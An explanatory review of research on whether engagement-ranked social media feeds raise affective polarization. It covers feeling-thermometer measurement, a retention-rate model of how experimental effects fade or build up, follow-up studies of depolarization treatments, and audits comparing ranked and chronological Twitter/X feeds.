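# Social media ranking algorithms and affective polarization: can short experiments detect lasting change?

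## Affective polarization, ranked feeds and four meanings of "effect"

Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own political party (the in-party) and toward the party they oppose (the out-party). *A New Measure of Affective Polarization* (Campos and Federico, 2025) traces the concept to a 2012 paper by Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes. Later, several large social media platforms stopped showing posts in order of time and began to rank them by how likely each user was to click, like, reply or keep watching. Instagram and Twitter switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). Since 2020, researchers have tried to find out whether such ranking makes partisans colder toward each other by changing what people see in their feeds and then asking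 them how they feel about the parties.

Affective polarization is distinct from disagreement over policy, which political scientists call ideological or issue polarization. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* points out that two people can want nearly the same things on taxes and immigration and still think each other selfish or untrustworthy. Many researchers explain this through social identity theory, which holds that belonging to a group is enough to make people favour it over its rivals. The two forms of polarization may still be connected. Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) argues that people have some reason to like the other party less when the parties' programmes have moved apart.

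### Measuring warmth

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, asks respondents to rate each party from 0 to 100 degrees. Ratings above 50 are warm, ratings below 50 are cold, and 50 is neither. The affective polarization score is the in-party's rating minus the out-party's, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 scores 55.

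That gap can shrink to 50 in several ways. The person may warm to the other side (75 and 25), cool toward their own (70 and 20), or do a little of both (72 and 22). The score is the same in each case, but only the first change is purely a gain for anyone who hopes for goodwill between citizens. Studies that record only out-party warmth would miss the second change. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) altered the feeds of several thousand Americans and found that people grew warmer toward the other side and cooler toward their own.

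Stray and colleagues combined the thermometer with a measure of social distance, which asked how comfortable people would be as friends with someone from the other party. Other researchers have counted the good and bad traits people attribute to each party, or timed their automatic associations. Campos and Federico think all these measures capture too little. They propose a nine-question scale with three parts: whether people see the other party's members as fundamentally different, whether they dislike and avoid them, and whether they treat their own party identity as a moral matter. The three parts relate differently to other political attitudes, which suggests that a single thermometer rating leaves something out.

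It is also unclear whom people have in mind when they rate "the Democratic Party" or "the Republican Party". Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues (2026), in *The evolving study of political polarization*, distinguish horizontal polarization, which concerns fellow citizens, from vertical polarization, which concerns parties and their leaders. Campos and Federico point to experimental evidence that people rate the other party's voters more warmly than the party itself or its politicians. A feed with fewer angry politicians could therefore change a party's thermometer rating without changing how people regard its voters. Good Authority also warns that the thermometer does not measure hatred.

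### The American trend and the dispute over its consequences

Americans like their own party about as much as they did in the 1970s. In the ANES figures that the University of Arizona presents, the average in-party rating was 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024. Over the same period, the average out-party rating fell from 48.0 to 20.6, so the gap between the two ratings roughly doubled.

Some of that fall comes from a change in the survey. ANES relied on interviewers until 2012, when it added an online version, and people give harsher ratings when they fill in a form by themselves. Good Authority puts the difference at roughly 6 to 8 degrees. Among people who spoke to an interviewer, the out-party's average rating still fell substantially, though by less, from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. In *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*,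 Tyler and Iyengar (2023) found that the gap grew by 27.1 degrees between 1980 and 2020 in the full data, but by 18.9 degrees, about 70 percent as much, when they held the survey method constant. They also found that a long political survey attracts unusually strong partisans, but correcting for this reduced the increase by only about 5 percent.

Extreme ratings have changed more than the average rating. Tyler and Iyengar report that 8 percent of partisans rated the other party zero in 2000 and 40 percent did in 2020, although the survey's move online probably accounts for part of that increase.

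Researchers disagree about whether affective polarization damages democracy. The worry is that people who cannot stand the other party will find it harder to accept its victories or grant it the rights they claim for their own side. *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* (Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues, 2021) linked affective polarization to support for constitutional protections such as checks and balances, though the link depended on which party held the presidency. Campos and Federico reviewed the wider literature and found little evidence that the thermometer gap is associated with weaker democratic commitments. But their nine-question scale does correlate with support for anti-democratic acts by politicians and for political violence, so some of the disagreement may be due to how affective polarization is measured.

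Experiments have not settled whether reducing partisan dislike strengthens support for democratic norms. Lars Erik Berntzen and colleagues ran an experiment in nine democracies, summarized in the University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* They told a third of their participants that political opponents have a lot in common and had them write down at least three similarities. The exercise warmed people toward their opponents by 3 to 10 degrees on the feeling thermometer. It also made them less willing to discriminate and more supportive of democratic principles, except in the United States. The review *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?* finds scant evidence that partisan dislike leads directly to the erosion of democratic institutions, but concludes that it has probably made them harder to run. Most feed experiments take place in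 the United States, so when one shifts feelings by a few degrees, a claim that it also affected democratic norms needs separate evidence.

### How a ranked feed orders posts

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. A ranking algorithm has a larger pool to choose from and has to decide what goes on top. X, formerly Twitter, published the code for its "For You" feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported, and released a fuller version in May. The documentation from X (2026) describes the sequence. The system gathers recent posts from followed accounts and adds posts by strangers that resemble what the user has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked or muted accounts. A neural network then estimates, from the user's history of likes, replies and shares, the probability that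 this user will take each of some fifteen actions on each remaining post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

The system lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, and the posts with the highest totals go into the feed.

A post's rank depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of engagement. Twitter published a set of weights for an earlier version of its formula, and *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) lists three of them: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a photograph of a lighthouse has a 10 percent chance of a like from a given user, a 1 percent chance of a retweet and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply. Its score is 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.0675, or about 0.13. Suppose a jab at the opposing party has a 4 percent chance of a like, a 2 percent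 chance of a retweet and a 3 percent chance of a reply. Its score is 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.405, or about 0.45. Nothing in the formula concerns politics or hostility, but the jab scores much higher with fewer than half the expected likes because more people reply to argue with it.

Real ranking algorithms often have hundreds of extra terms, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with staff from seven major platforms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that companies also change the weights frequently. Some terms work against hostile posts. On X, for example, a high predicted chance that the user will block, mute or report lowers a post's ranking. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. The arithmetic therefore gives a reason to suspect that ranking favours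 hostility, but data are needed to show whether it does.

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that in the Facebook and Twitter posts they studied, those about political opponents were shared about twice as often as those about the author's own side. Whether a post was about opponents predicted sharing far better than emotional language did. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* shows that this pattern can change. Among American partisan accounts in 2024, hostility was usually the best predictor of engagement, but solidarity became a stronger predictor after the attempt on Donald Trump's life and after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

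Engagement figures cannot separate the algorithm's contribution from users' own choices, since many people follow combative accounts on purpose. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by comparing each user's ranked Twitter feed with a chronological feed from the accounts that user followed. The ranked tweets expressed 0.24 standard deviations more animosity toward the reader's political opponents, which is direct evidence of amplification on one platform in early 2023.

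### Reading an experiment

In a small study, Tyler and Iyengar suspected that a long run of political questions might make people's thermometer ratings more polarized. Half of their 1,000 respondents answered about 40 political questions, the other half answered questions about phones, food and leisure, and then everyone rated the parties. Respondents were given one questionnaire or the other by chance. This is called random assignment, and it is meant to make the two groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, which here was the political questions. The group that got the non-political questions was the control group, which shows what the ratings would have been without the treatment.

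The political questions changed the gap by −2.7 degrees, a small change in the opposite direction from what the researchers had suspected. A different sample of 1,000 people would have produced a somewhat different number, so researchers add a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. Here the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −9 to +3 degrees. It includes zero, so the experiment detected no effect. It also lies far below +10, so a true increase that large is very unlikely. An interval from −20 to +20 would also have included zero, but it would not have ruled out a large effect in either direction.

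Effects from studies that use different questions can be compared in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of answers in a sample. If thermometer gaps have an SD of 30 degrees, an effect of 3 degrees is 0.1 SD. But effects given in SDs can measure different things. The 0.24 SD that Milli and colleagues found is a difference between tweets, and readers' feelings may not change by as much.

Some people also don't receive the treatment they are assigned. They uninstall the software, or they read on a phone, where the browser extension that Stray and colleagues used did not work. An intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. If a new feed narrows the gap by 4 degrees among those who see it, and half of the people assigned to it never see it, the intention-to-treat effect is 2 degrees. Dropping people who did not comply would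 give a bigger number, but those who remained might no longer resemble the control group.

### Four effects

"The effect" of an algorithm can mean several things, though public debate tends to treat it as one. Suppose researchers rerank the feeds of a random half of their volunteers on September 1 and restore the normal order on December 1. They could be trying to measure any of four quantities.

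| Effect | When to compare the groups | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | During exposure or within about a day of it: September 2 | Do these posts move people's feelings at the time? |
| Sustained | After weeks or months, with the changed feed still in place: late November | What difference does it make to live with this feed? |
| Persistent | After the feed has returned to normal: the following March | Does anything remain once the exposure stops? |
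| Platform-wide | No date will do, because most users' feeds never changed | What would follow if everyone's feed changed, and people's posts with it? |

An immediate effect is a poor guide to a sustained one. The effect of a new feed may shrink as people get used to it or stop using it, or it may grow as small daily effects add up. It can even change sign, as some of the platforms' own tests of user activity show. Cunningham and colleagues recount that when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of the comparison group. At Facebook, a random group of users whose feeds had fewer quality controls was more active after one month but less active after two years. These tests measured use of the platform, and feelings toward a party may follow a different course.

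An effect can also be sustained without being persistent. If each day's posts make people a little warmer toward the other party but the warmth fades within a week, a new feed would keep the gap smaller for as long as it ran, and the effect would disappear soon after it ended. A company considering a permanent change needs to know the sustained effect. A claim that one election season on Facebook lastingly changed voters' feelings is about persistence, so testing it requires measuring those feelings after the season is over. Stray and colleagues call their results sustainable because a platform could run the new algorithms indefinitely, which does not require the change in feeling to outlast the feed.

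The platform-wide effect is the hardest to measure, because in an ordinary experiment the treated users still read posts from people who write for the old algorithm. If every feed changed, politicians, journalists and influencers might find that insults no longer bring them an audience, and users who felt less hostile might pass on less hostility. Stray and colleagues say their design cannot estimate these consequences, which they expect to enlarge the benefit. That is plausible, but people who post could also learn to game the new formula, and users who enjoy the fight could move to another site. Longer experiments do not solve this problem. Several platforms have kept random groups of users on largely chronological feeds for months or years, but as Cunningham and colleagues note, those comparisons measured only the effect on the people viewing the feeds, not on the people who post or the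 viewers' friends.

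## How attitude effects fade or add up: a simple model and follow-up surveys

Suppose a new feed makes people 2 degrees warmer toward the other party after one week. Whether that grows into a larger sustained effect, and whether any of it persists once the old feed returns, depends on how much of the warmth survives from one week to the next. A short equation describes the process:

E(t) = r · E(t−1) + b

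Here E(t), the effect at the end of week t, is the difference in degrees between people with the new feed and people with the old one. The push, b, is what one week of exposure adds to the effect. The retention rate, r, is the share of last week's effect that remains this week. It ranges from 0, where the whole effect fades within the week, to 1, where none of it fades. Before the experiment, the effect is zero.

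The first week produces an effect of b. By the end of the second, rb of that is left and the feed has added another b. The feed adds the same amount every week, but the amount that fades, (1 − r)E, grows with the effect E. The effect stops growing when the two amounts are equal, at E = b/(1 − r). Once exposure ends, the effect shrinks to r times its size each week, so after k weeks a share r^k is left.

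With a push of 2 degrees a week, three retention rates give these effects, in degrees:

| Retention rate | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Plateau | Four weeks after exposure stops at the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| r = 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.75 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| r = 0.9 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 20 | 13.1 |

The rows are identical in week 1, so a one-week experiment would measure an effect of 2 degrees in each case, even though one of these feeds would eventually move people by 20 degrees. That is about as much as the American thermometer gap grew between 1980 and 2020 when measured with the same survey method.

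How long an experiment has to run also depends on r. After n weeks, the effect has reached a share 1 − r^n of its plateau. If r is 0.5, it reaches 94 percent in four weeks. If r is 0.9, it reaches 34 percent in four weeks and 72 percent in twelve. In a ten-day experiment, such as one that researchers ran on X, the effect would reach 63 percent of its plateau if r is 0.5 and 14 percent if r is 0.9.

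The same arithmetic applies when an experiment removes hostile posts from a feed. People who have used a platform for years may already have reached the plateau of the old feed. If its hostile posts made someone 20 degrees colder, and r is 0.9, that person will still be 13 degrees colder four weeks after the posts disappear. A four-week experiment would measure only 7 degrees of the eventual 20-degree improvement. So a small benefit in a short experiment could mean that the old feed did little harm, or that it did a lot of harm that fades slowly.

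Researchers can estimate r in two ways. They can measure the effect repeatedly while exposure continues, since the second week's effect divided by the first week's is 1 + r. Or they can stop the exposure and survey the same people again later, since the share of the effect left after one week is r. Researchers running survey experiments usually use the second method because it requires only another questionnaire.

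### What the equation leaves out

The model assumes that every week's push is the same size. A twentieth friendly post about the other party probably has less effect than the first, so the total effect levels off below b/(1 − r). Someone who already rates the other party at zero on the thermometer, as 40 percent of American partisans did in 2020, also cannot give a lower rating however hostile their feed becomes. Other people may notice that the feed has changed, find it preachy or dull, and scroll past the new posts or argue with them. The push would then shrink over time and might reverse.

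If the new feed led people to follow different accounts, they will keep seeing some of the same material after the experiment ends. Their feelings may then look durable when new posts are renewing them every day.

The model also assumes that all of the added warmth fades at the same rate. Suppose half of a 2-degree push is a passing mood, gone within a week, and the other half is a changed belief with a retention rate of 0.9. A follow-up one week later would measure 0.9 degrees, so r would appear to be 0.45 and the predicted plateau would be 3.6 degrees. The true plateau is 11 degrees, because the mood never contributes more than 1 degree but the belief builds up to 10. The same error would occur if most people forgot quickly and a few hardly forgot at all. Detecting it takes at least two follow-up surveys, because one can't show whether fading slows down.

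### Going back to people after a single treatment

Political scientists have devised many short exercises to reduce dislike of the other party, and some have surveyed the same participants again days or weeks later. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 such treatments from 25 published studies. The treatments included correcting false beliefs about the other party, encouraging conversations with opponents, and presenting calls for civility from party leaders. The average treatment reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect decayed within two weeks.

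Dartmouth's own account, *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, adds that 75 percent of the improvement had disappeared after one week and nearly all of it after two. That puts r at about 0.25. If r stays constant, a 5.4-point effect would shrink to 1.4 points after one week and 0.3 after two, so the simple model fits both observations.

A larger experiment found slower fading. Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, invited academics and campaigners to submit ideas for treatments, chose 25 of the 252 submissions, and tested them side by side on 32,059 Americans. They measured animosity by averaging a thermometer rating of the other party with a test of generosity, in which participants divided 50 cents with a stranger who supported that party. Twenty-three of the treatments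 reduced animosity. The most effective, a video of British people who disagreed about politics but got on well, reduced it by 10.5 points.

About two weeks later, the researchers resurveyed 8,644 participants from the control groups and ten of the treatments that had worked. Six of the ten still had a statistically significant effect on animosity, and on average 32 percent of the original effect remained. If the same share of the effect remained each week, that share, r, was the square root of 0.32, or about 0.57.

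The different mix of treatments may explain part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.57. Voelkel and colleagues followed up ten treatments, including the seven with the largest initial effects, and suggest that larger effects were more likely to endure. But "endure" here partly means "remain large enough to detect", so a weak treatment can fail the significance test without fading any faster than a strong one. If every treatment keeps a third of its effect, one that began at 10 points still has an easily detected 3.3, while one that began at 3 points has 1 and may seem to have vanished.

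Conversations demand more of participants than a video does, but their effects don't clearly last longer. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* describes an experiment in which members of opposing parties talked to each other about their perfect day. Affective polarization fell by as much as it had risen over roughly two decades, but the effect was gone within three months. With r at 0.9, about a quarter of the effect would have remained at that point.

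Follow-ups of this kind need a control group that stays untreated, which is not always possible. de Jong (2024), in *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters*, paired 582 Labour and Conservative voters for ten-minute online chats about immigration or redistribution, after which participants had more sympathy for the other side's voters. The organisation that owned the chat platform wanted every participant to have a conversation, so the control group chatted too, after answering the survey questions. When de Jong surveyed everyone again two to three weeks later, no untreated group remained, and events in the meantime could have changed attitudes in both groups. The experiment is therefore good evidence of an immediate effect but provides little evidence about r.

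### Why some effects last longer

The most systematic evidence on fading concerns policy opinions. For *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Coppock (2017) ran 18 experiments on subjects such as gun control, free trade and the death penalty, and questioned participants again after about ten days. On average, 44 percent of the initial effect remained (standard error 2 percentage points). This implies a weekly r of about 0.56, very close to the figure from the megastudy.

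The average conceals large differences, and Coppock had a theory about where they would come from. In this theory an attitude is a weighted sum of the considerations that come to mind. Someone's view of gun control might be

0.5 × (concern for public safety) + 0.2 × (concern for individual rights)

where each term in brackets stands for how strongly that consideration favours or opposes a law. A question that dwells on mass shootings may raise the first weight from 0.5 to 0.8 for a few minutes. The person has learned nothing, and the weight soon drifts back. A report that a similar law reduced deaths elsewhere instead adds a new term to the sum. It may lose some of its weight with time, but the person now knows something they didn't know before.

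Coppock sorted the experiments by how much they relied on new information and predicted how well each effect would last. After ten days, 18 percent of the effect remained where Coppock had predicted weak persistence, 34 percent where the prediction was moderate, and 58 percent where it was strong. Describing gun control in terms of safety or of rights had a clear effect at first but none at the follow-up. Research evidence on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93 percent of its effect. The size of an initial effect did not predict the share that remained, which is another reason to doubt that a treatment's strength alone makes its effect fade more slowly.

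One of these experiments had an extra follow-up, and its results don't fit a constant retention rate. Participants read newspaper opinion pieces on one of five subjects, including a flat tax and the funding of Amtrak, the national passenger railway. After ten days, 52 percent of the effect remained. At a constant rate, 14 percent would have remained after thirty days, but Coppock found 50 percent, so almost all of the fading happened in the first ten days.

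A ranking algorithm could affect either part of Coppock's sum. If it fills the top of the feed with familiar insults, it mostly gives old grievances more weight, and the effect should fade soon after the insults stop. If it shows a Democrat that many Republicans hold a view the Democrat had thought rare among them, some of the change could last. But findings about opinions on Amtrak may not carry over to feelings about a party. Few people hear about Amtrak in the month after reading an article on it, while partisans encounter new reasons to dislike the other side every day. The effects of the treatments that Holliday and colleagues pooled faded much faster than those of the opinion pieces, even though many of the treatments also corrected false beliefs.

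Part of the effect that fades may never have been a change of attitude. Participants who have just watched a video about getting along with political opponents can guess what answers the researchers hope for, and some will give those answers. Two weeks later they feel less pressure to do so. This inflates the first measurement and makes the real change look less lasting than it is. The problem is less of a concern in experiments that quietly alter a feed, since participants may not know what has changed.

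### Repeating the treatment

In the model, the effects of repeated exposure add up by an amount that depends on r. Holliday and colleagues tested whether effects on feelings toward the other party add up. In one experiment with 3,500 respondents, some received several treatments in a single sitting. In another with more than 5,000, some received a repeat treatment later. Neither approach produced substantially larger or longer-lasting reductions in animosity than a single treatment.

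This is evidence against large cumulative effects, but it is weaker evidence against the model than it may seem. If r is 0.25, a second treatment one week after the first should bring the total to only 1.25 times the effect of one. For an average treatment, that means 6.8 points instead of 5.4, and the difference would disappear within weeks. The failure of stacking is more informative, because several treatments in one sitting leave no time for fading, yet their effects still don't add up in full. Saturation would produce this result.

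Matt Hall, Brittany Solomon and their colleagues had more success with three brief treatments given over a week. These showed members of the two parties interacting in a friendly way, learning what the other side really thought and discovering what they had in common. According to the Rooney Center's *New article published by Matt Hall and Brittany Solomon* (2025), the treatments reduced animosity for at least a month. The effect extended to someone from the other party whom each participant knew and had named before the treatments began, which makes it harder to dismiss as a change in how people rate an abstract group.

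A detectable effect after a month is hard to reconcile with an r of 0.25, which would leave 0.4 percent of the original effect. Even an r of 0.57 would leave only about 10 percent. So either these treatments had a higher retention rate, or their effect faded in two stages, as the effect of the opinion pieces did. The friendly encounters they showed resemble the treatments that worked best in the megastudy, which may have helped the effect last. Repetition may have helped too, but researchers would have to compare people who received several treatments with people who received one to establish that.

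*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* made that comparison for climate change. Its 2,588 participants read either one persuasive message or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and answered questions in five survey waves over up to ten weeks. One week after treatment, 32 percent of the effect remained among those who had read one message and 83 percent among those who had read three. After eight weeks the advantage had disappeared, and 6 to 8 percent of people remained persuaded in both groups.

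Three messages did not persuade people more, in absolute terms, than one message did. Repetition seems to have slowed the fading for a while without making the effect bigger. The increase from 32 to 83 percent therefore probably shouldn't be read as a rise in r to 0.83, which would put the plateau at nearly six times the weekly push. For a feed, the same pattern would mean a sustained effect about as large as the immediate one, followed by a somewhat slower return to normal.

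Boosters appear to work better when the aim is to help people remember a skill. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) studied messages, games and videos that teach people to resist misleading claims, and found that reminders designed to strengthen memory made the protection last longer. Such reminders can help someone remember how to spot a manipulative headline, but they may do less to preserve feelings, because a Democrat can remember a pleasant video about Republicans and no longer feel warmly toward them.

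### How hard accumulation is to measure

Partisan news is more like a feed than a civility exercise is, because people return to it repeatedly. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with material in the style of conservative-leaning Fox News and liberal-leaning MSNBC. They compared the policy opinions of people who saw partisan material with those of people who saw something about groceries or cooking.

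In the first experiment, participants read a short article about legalizing marijuana. The Fox article moved opinion in a conservative direction by 0.13 SD at first and 0.21 SD two weeks later, although participants had chosen another article to read in between. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point. In the other two experiments, participants were asked how many large technology companies the government should break up. An MSNBC video raised the number by 0.49 companies on the day and 0.23 a week later, so 47 percent of the effect remained. A Fox video lowered it by 0.31 on the day and 0.11 a week later, so 37 percent remained, though the later effect could be due to chance. In the text version, the Fox effect was almost gone after a week, while the MSNBC effect was slightly larger than at the start.

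Taken literally, these numbers give weekly retention rates from about zero to more than one. Most of that spread is probably noise. The retention rate is the later effect divided by the initial effect, so when both are uncertain and the initial effect is small, it can take almost any value. Only 38 percent of participants completed the second survey in the text experiment on technology companies, and 54 percent did in the video experiment. Baum and colleagues found no sign that dropping out depended on which material people had seen, but the smaller samples made the later estimates less precise. Still, the experiments establish that some effects of a single article or clip last for a week.

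Baum and colleagues could not establish whether two articles have a larger effect than one. The marijuana experiment randomly assigned some people to a partisan article in both of the first two weeks, but no combination of articles had more than 148 readers. The confidence interval for two Fox articles ran from about −5 to almost +6 times the effect of one. They then calculated that, even if a second article added as much as the first and nothing faded in between, a proper test would need 12,146 participants for the simplest design, with Fox alone, and 36,439 for the full design with both channels.

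Fading makes accumulation even harder to detect. Under the retention model, someone who reads an article in both weeks differs from someone who reads one only in the second week by r times b, the part of the first article's effect that remains. If r is 0.5, that difference is half of what the calculation assumed. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the sample needed to detect it, so the simplest design would require nearly 50,000 people. We can therefore infer almost nothing about whether accumulation happens from how little direct evidence of it there is.

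### From one-off treatments to daily feeds

The follow-up surveys can still give a rough forecast. Suppose again that a changed feed adds 2 degrees of warmth in its first week, and that this warmth fades as quickly as the effects of single treatments did:

| Source of the retention rate | Share of effect left | Weekly r | Plateau | Four weeks after the feed returns to normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
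| Holliday and colleagues, partisan animosity | 25% after 1 week | 0.25 | 2.7 degrees | 0.01 degrees |
| *Repeated Messaging*, one message on climate change | 32% after 1 week | 0.32 | 2.9 degrees | 0.03 degrees |
| Coppock, policy opinions | 44% after 10 days | 0.56 | 4.6 degrees | 0.5 degrees |
| Voelkel and colleagues, partisan animosity | 32% after 2 weeks | 0.57 | 4.6 degrees | 0.5 degrees |

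On these figures, a feed's sustained effect would be about 1.3 to 2.3 times its first-week effect, and almost none of it would remain a month after the experiment ended. A study lasting four or five weeks would capture nearly all of the sustained effect. None of the rates is close to the 0.9 needed for small weekly effects to add up to 20 degrees.

But a one-off treatment and a changed feed leave people in different surroundings. After a one-off treatment, treated and untreated participants return to the same news, friends and feeds, which pull both groups back toward the same level of feeling. Sean Westwood, one of the researchers behind the pooled study, describes such treatments as working against "a powerful, unending tide". A changed feed alters part of people's surroundings, so its users settle at a different level and stay there for as long as the change lasts. Rapid fading is then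 partly encouraging, because if feelings follow surroundings closely, a better feed will have its full effect within weeks. Voelkel and colleagues make a related point when they name feed algorithms among the more promising ways to repeat an effect that a single treatment cannot sustain.

A feed is only part of anyone's surroundings, however, and its weekly push may be small. Researchers design survey treatments to change feelings and pay people to sit through them, whereas a reranked feed swaps some posts for others among hundreds, most of which users skim. It would be a mistake to assume that a feed delivers something like the average treatment's 5.4 points every day. A weekly r of 0.25 is equivalent to a daily rate of 0.82, so a daily push of 5.4 points would level off at about 30. The failure of stacked treatments and the results for repeated climate messages both suggest that the gains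 from a daily treatment, such as a civility video, would run out long before that. The size of b has to be estimated from experiments on feeds themselves.

The forecast could also be wrong if a small part of the effect fades slowly, as it did with the opinion pieces. If 1.8 of the 2 degrees faded within days and the other 0.2 were permanent, a follow-up survey would almost certainly miss what remained, and the effect would seem to have vanished. But if the feed ran for a year and each week left another 0.2 degrees, the total would exceed 10 degrees.

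## Audits of real feeds and surveys taken during ordinary use

How much a ranked feed polarizes people in a week depends on how much more hostility it shows them and how they react to it. Researchers can observe both without changing anyone's feed. Some have compared the posts an algorithm selects with those a chronological feed would have shown the same person. Others have surveyed people about their feelings during an ordinary day.

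The main reason to expect more hostility in a ranked feed is that posts about political opponents are shared more. According to Hedrih's *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (2025), Rathje and colleagues measured this in nearly 3 million posts, all from news media accounts or members of Congress. Their finding is therefore about how audiences respond to professional communicators, and it is a correlation. Stray and colleagues cite causal evidence from a field experiment on toxic posts by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) defines toxic posts as rude, disrespectful or hostile, but they need not be political.

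### Two feeds for the same person

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues paid 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension and answer questions about their feeds. The extension copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected, while an overlay hid them from the participant. At the same time, the researchers requested the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were in both sets. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one. They could take part up to four times, which gave the researchers 1,730 pairs of feeds.

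If participants considered a tweet political, they reported which way it leaned and whether it expressed hostility toward the other side. They also rated how it made them feel about "people or groups" on the Left and on the Right. In the table, these ratings run from −2 ("much worse") to +2 ("much better"), and non-political tweets count as zero.

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
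| Political tweets that attack the side opposed to their author's | 38% | 46% |
| Political tweets that express anger | 52% | 62% |
| Political tweets from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| Political tweets from the other side | 11% | 16% |
| Average feeling toward the other side after a tweet | −0.108 | −0.147 |
| Average feeling toward the reader's own side after a tweet | +0.060 | +0.074 |
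| Wish to see such political tweets (−1 = no, +1 = yes) | 0.52 | 0.47 |

The first row includes attacks on both the reader's own side and the other side. Most tweets were not political, so these attacks were a small part of what people saw. Among all tweets, Milli and colleagues found attacks in 8.5 percent of the chronological feed and 11.6 percent of the ranked one, a difference of about three tweets per hundred. Labels from the language model GPT-4 showed the same overall pattern for the same tweets, so readers' own biases are unlikely to have produced the difference.

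Here the algorithm showed people more tweets from their political opponents, contrary to the common fear that algorithms hide opponents from each other. People still felt worse about the other side afterward, possibly because the additional tweets included attacks on the people reading them.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) also found that X's ranked feed contained more toxic and polarizing posts than its chronological feed. The audit used 1,120 accounts for 24 days after the 2024 US election. A language model operated each account according to a fixed persona, deciding which posts to like and whom to follow. The ranked feed promoted right-leaning posts to personas on both sides and showed right-leaning personas fewer posts from the left, so whether ranking shows people more posts from the other side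 may depend on their own politics. Because the users were artificial, the audit could not measure how people would feel about the posts the algorithm selected.

### How readers reacted

In Milli and colleagues' comparison, the ranked tweets made readers feel worse about the other side by 0.17 SD and better about their own by 0.08 SD. Left-leaning and right-leaning readers both felt worse about the other side, but only right-leaning readers clearly felt better about their own. The ranked tweets also made readers angrier, by 0.27 SD, and slightly happier, by 0.12 SD.

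An SD in this study is the spread of people's average answers about their chronological tweets. This unit is small and can't be converted into degrees on a feeling thermometer. On the answer scale, the effect on feelings toward the other side is about 0.04 points, as if one tweet in 25 had changed a reader's answer from "the same as before" to "worse". In another audit that Milli and colleagues cite, people saw an average of 30 tweets per session, so ranking would add about one such reaction per session. The chronological feed also worsened feelings toward the other side, and ranking made that effect about a third larger.

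These answers describe reactions to single tweets, which can occur without changing a settled attitude. A Republican who rates the Democratic Party at 15 degrees can answer "worse" after five tweets in a row and still rate it at 15 the next morning. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may not persist. Their design could not have detected persistence, because everyone read both sets of tweets in one sitting and nobody used only one of the feeds over time.

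The size of the immediate effect is also uncertain. An infuriating tweet may affect a reader's answers about the next one, even when the two come from different feeds, and this would make the feeds look more alike than they are. But answering questions about every tweet makes people pay attention to posts they would normally scroll past, which probably strengthens their reactions. The participants were unusual too, since 77 percent leaned left and 53 percent were under 35.

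### Posts that people answer but do not want

Readers liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 SD. The averages in the last row of the table are still well above zero, so people did not reject the political tweets outright. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform.

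Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and fewer attacks than Twitter's ranked feed. Almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Readers' feelings toward the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. Asking people what they want may therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it less partisan. When a reader wanted several tweets equally, favouring the ones without hostility greatly reduced attacks without tilting the feed toward the reader's own side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, however, far fewer than a platform has.

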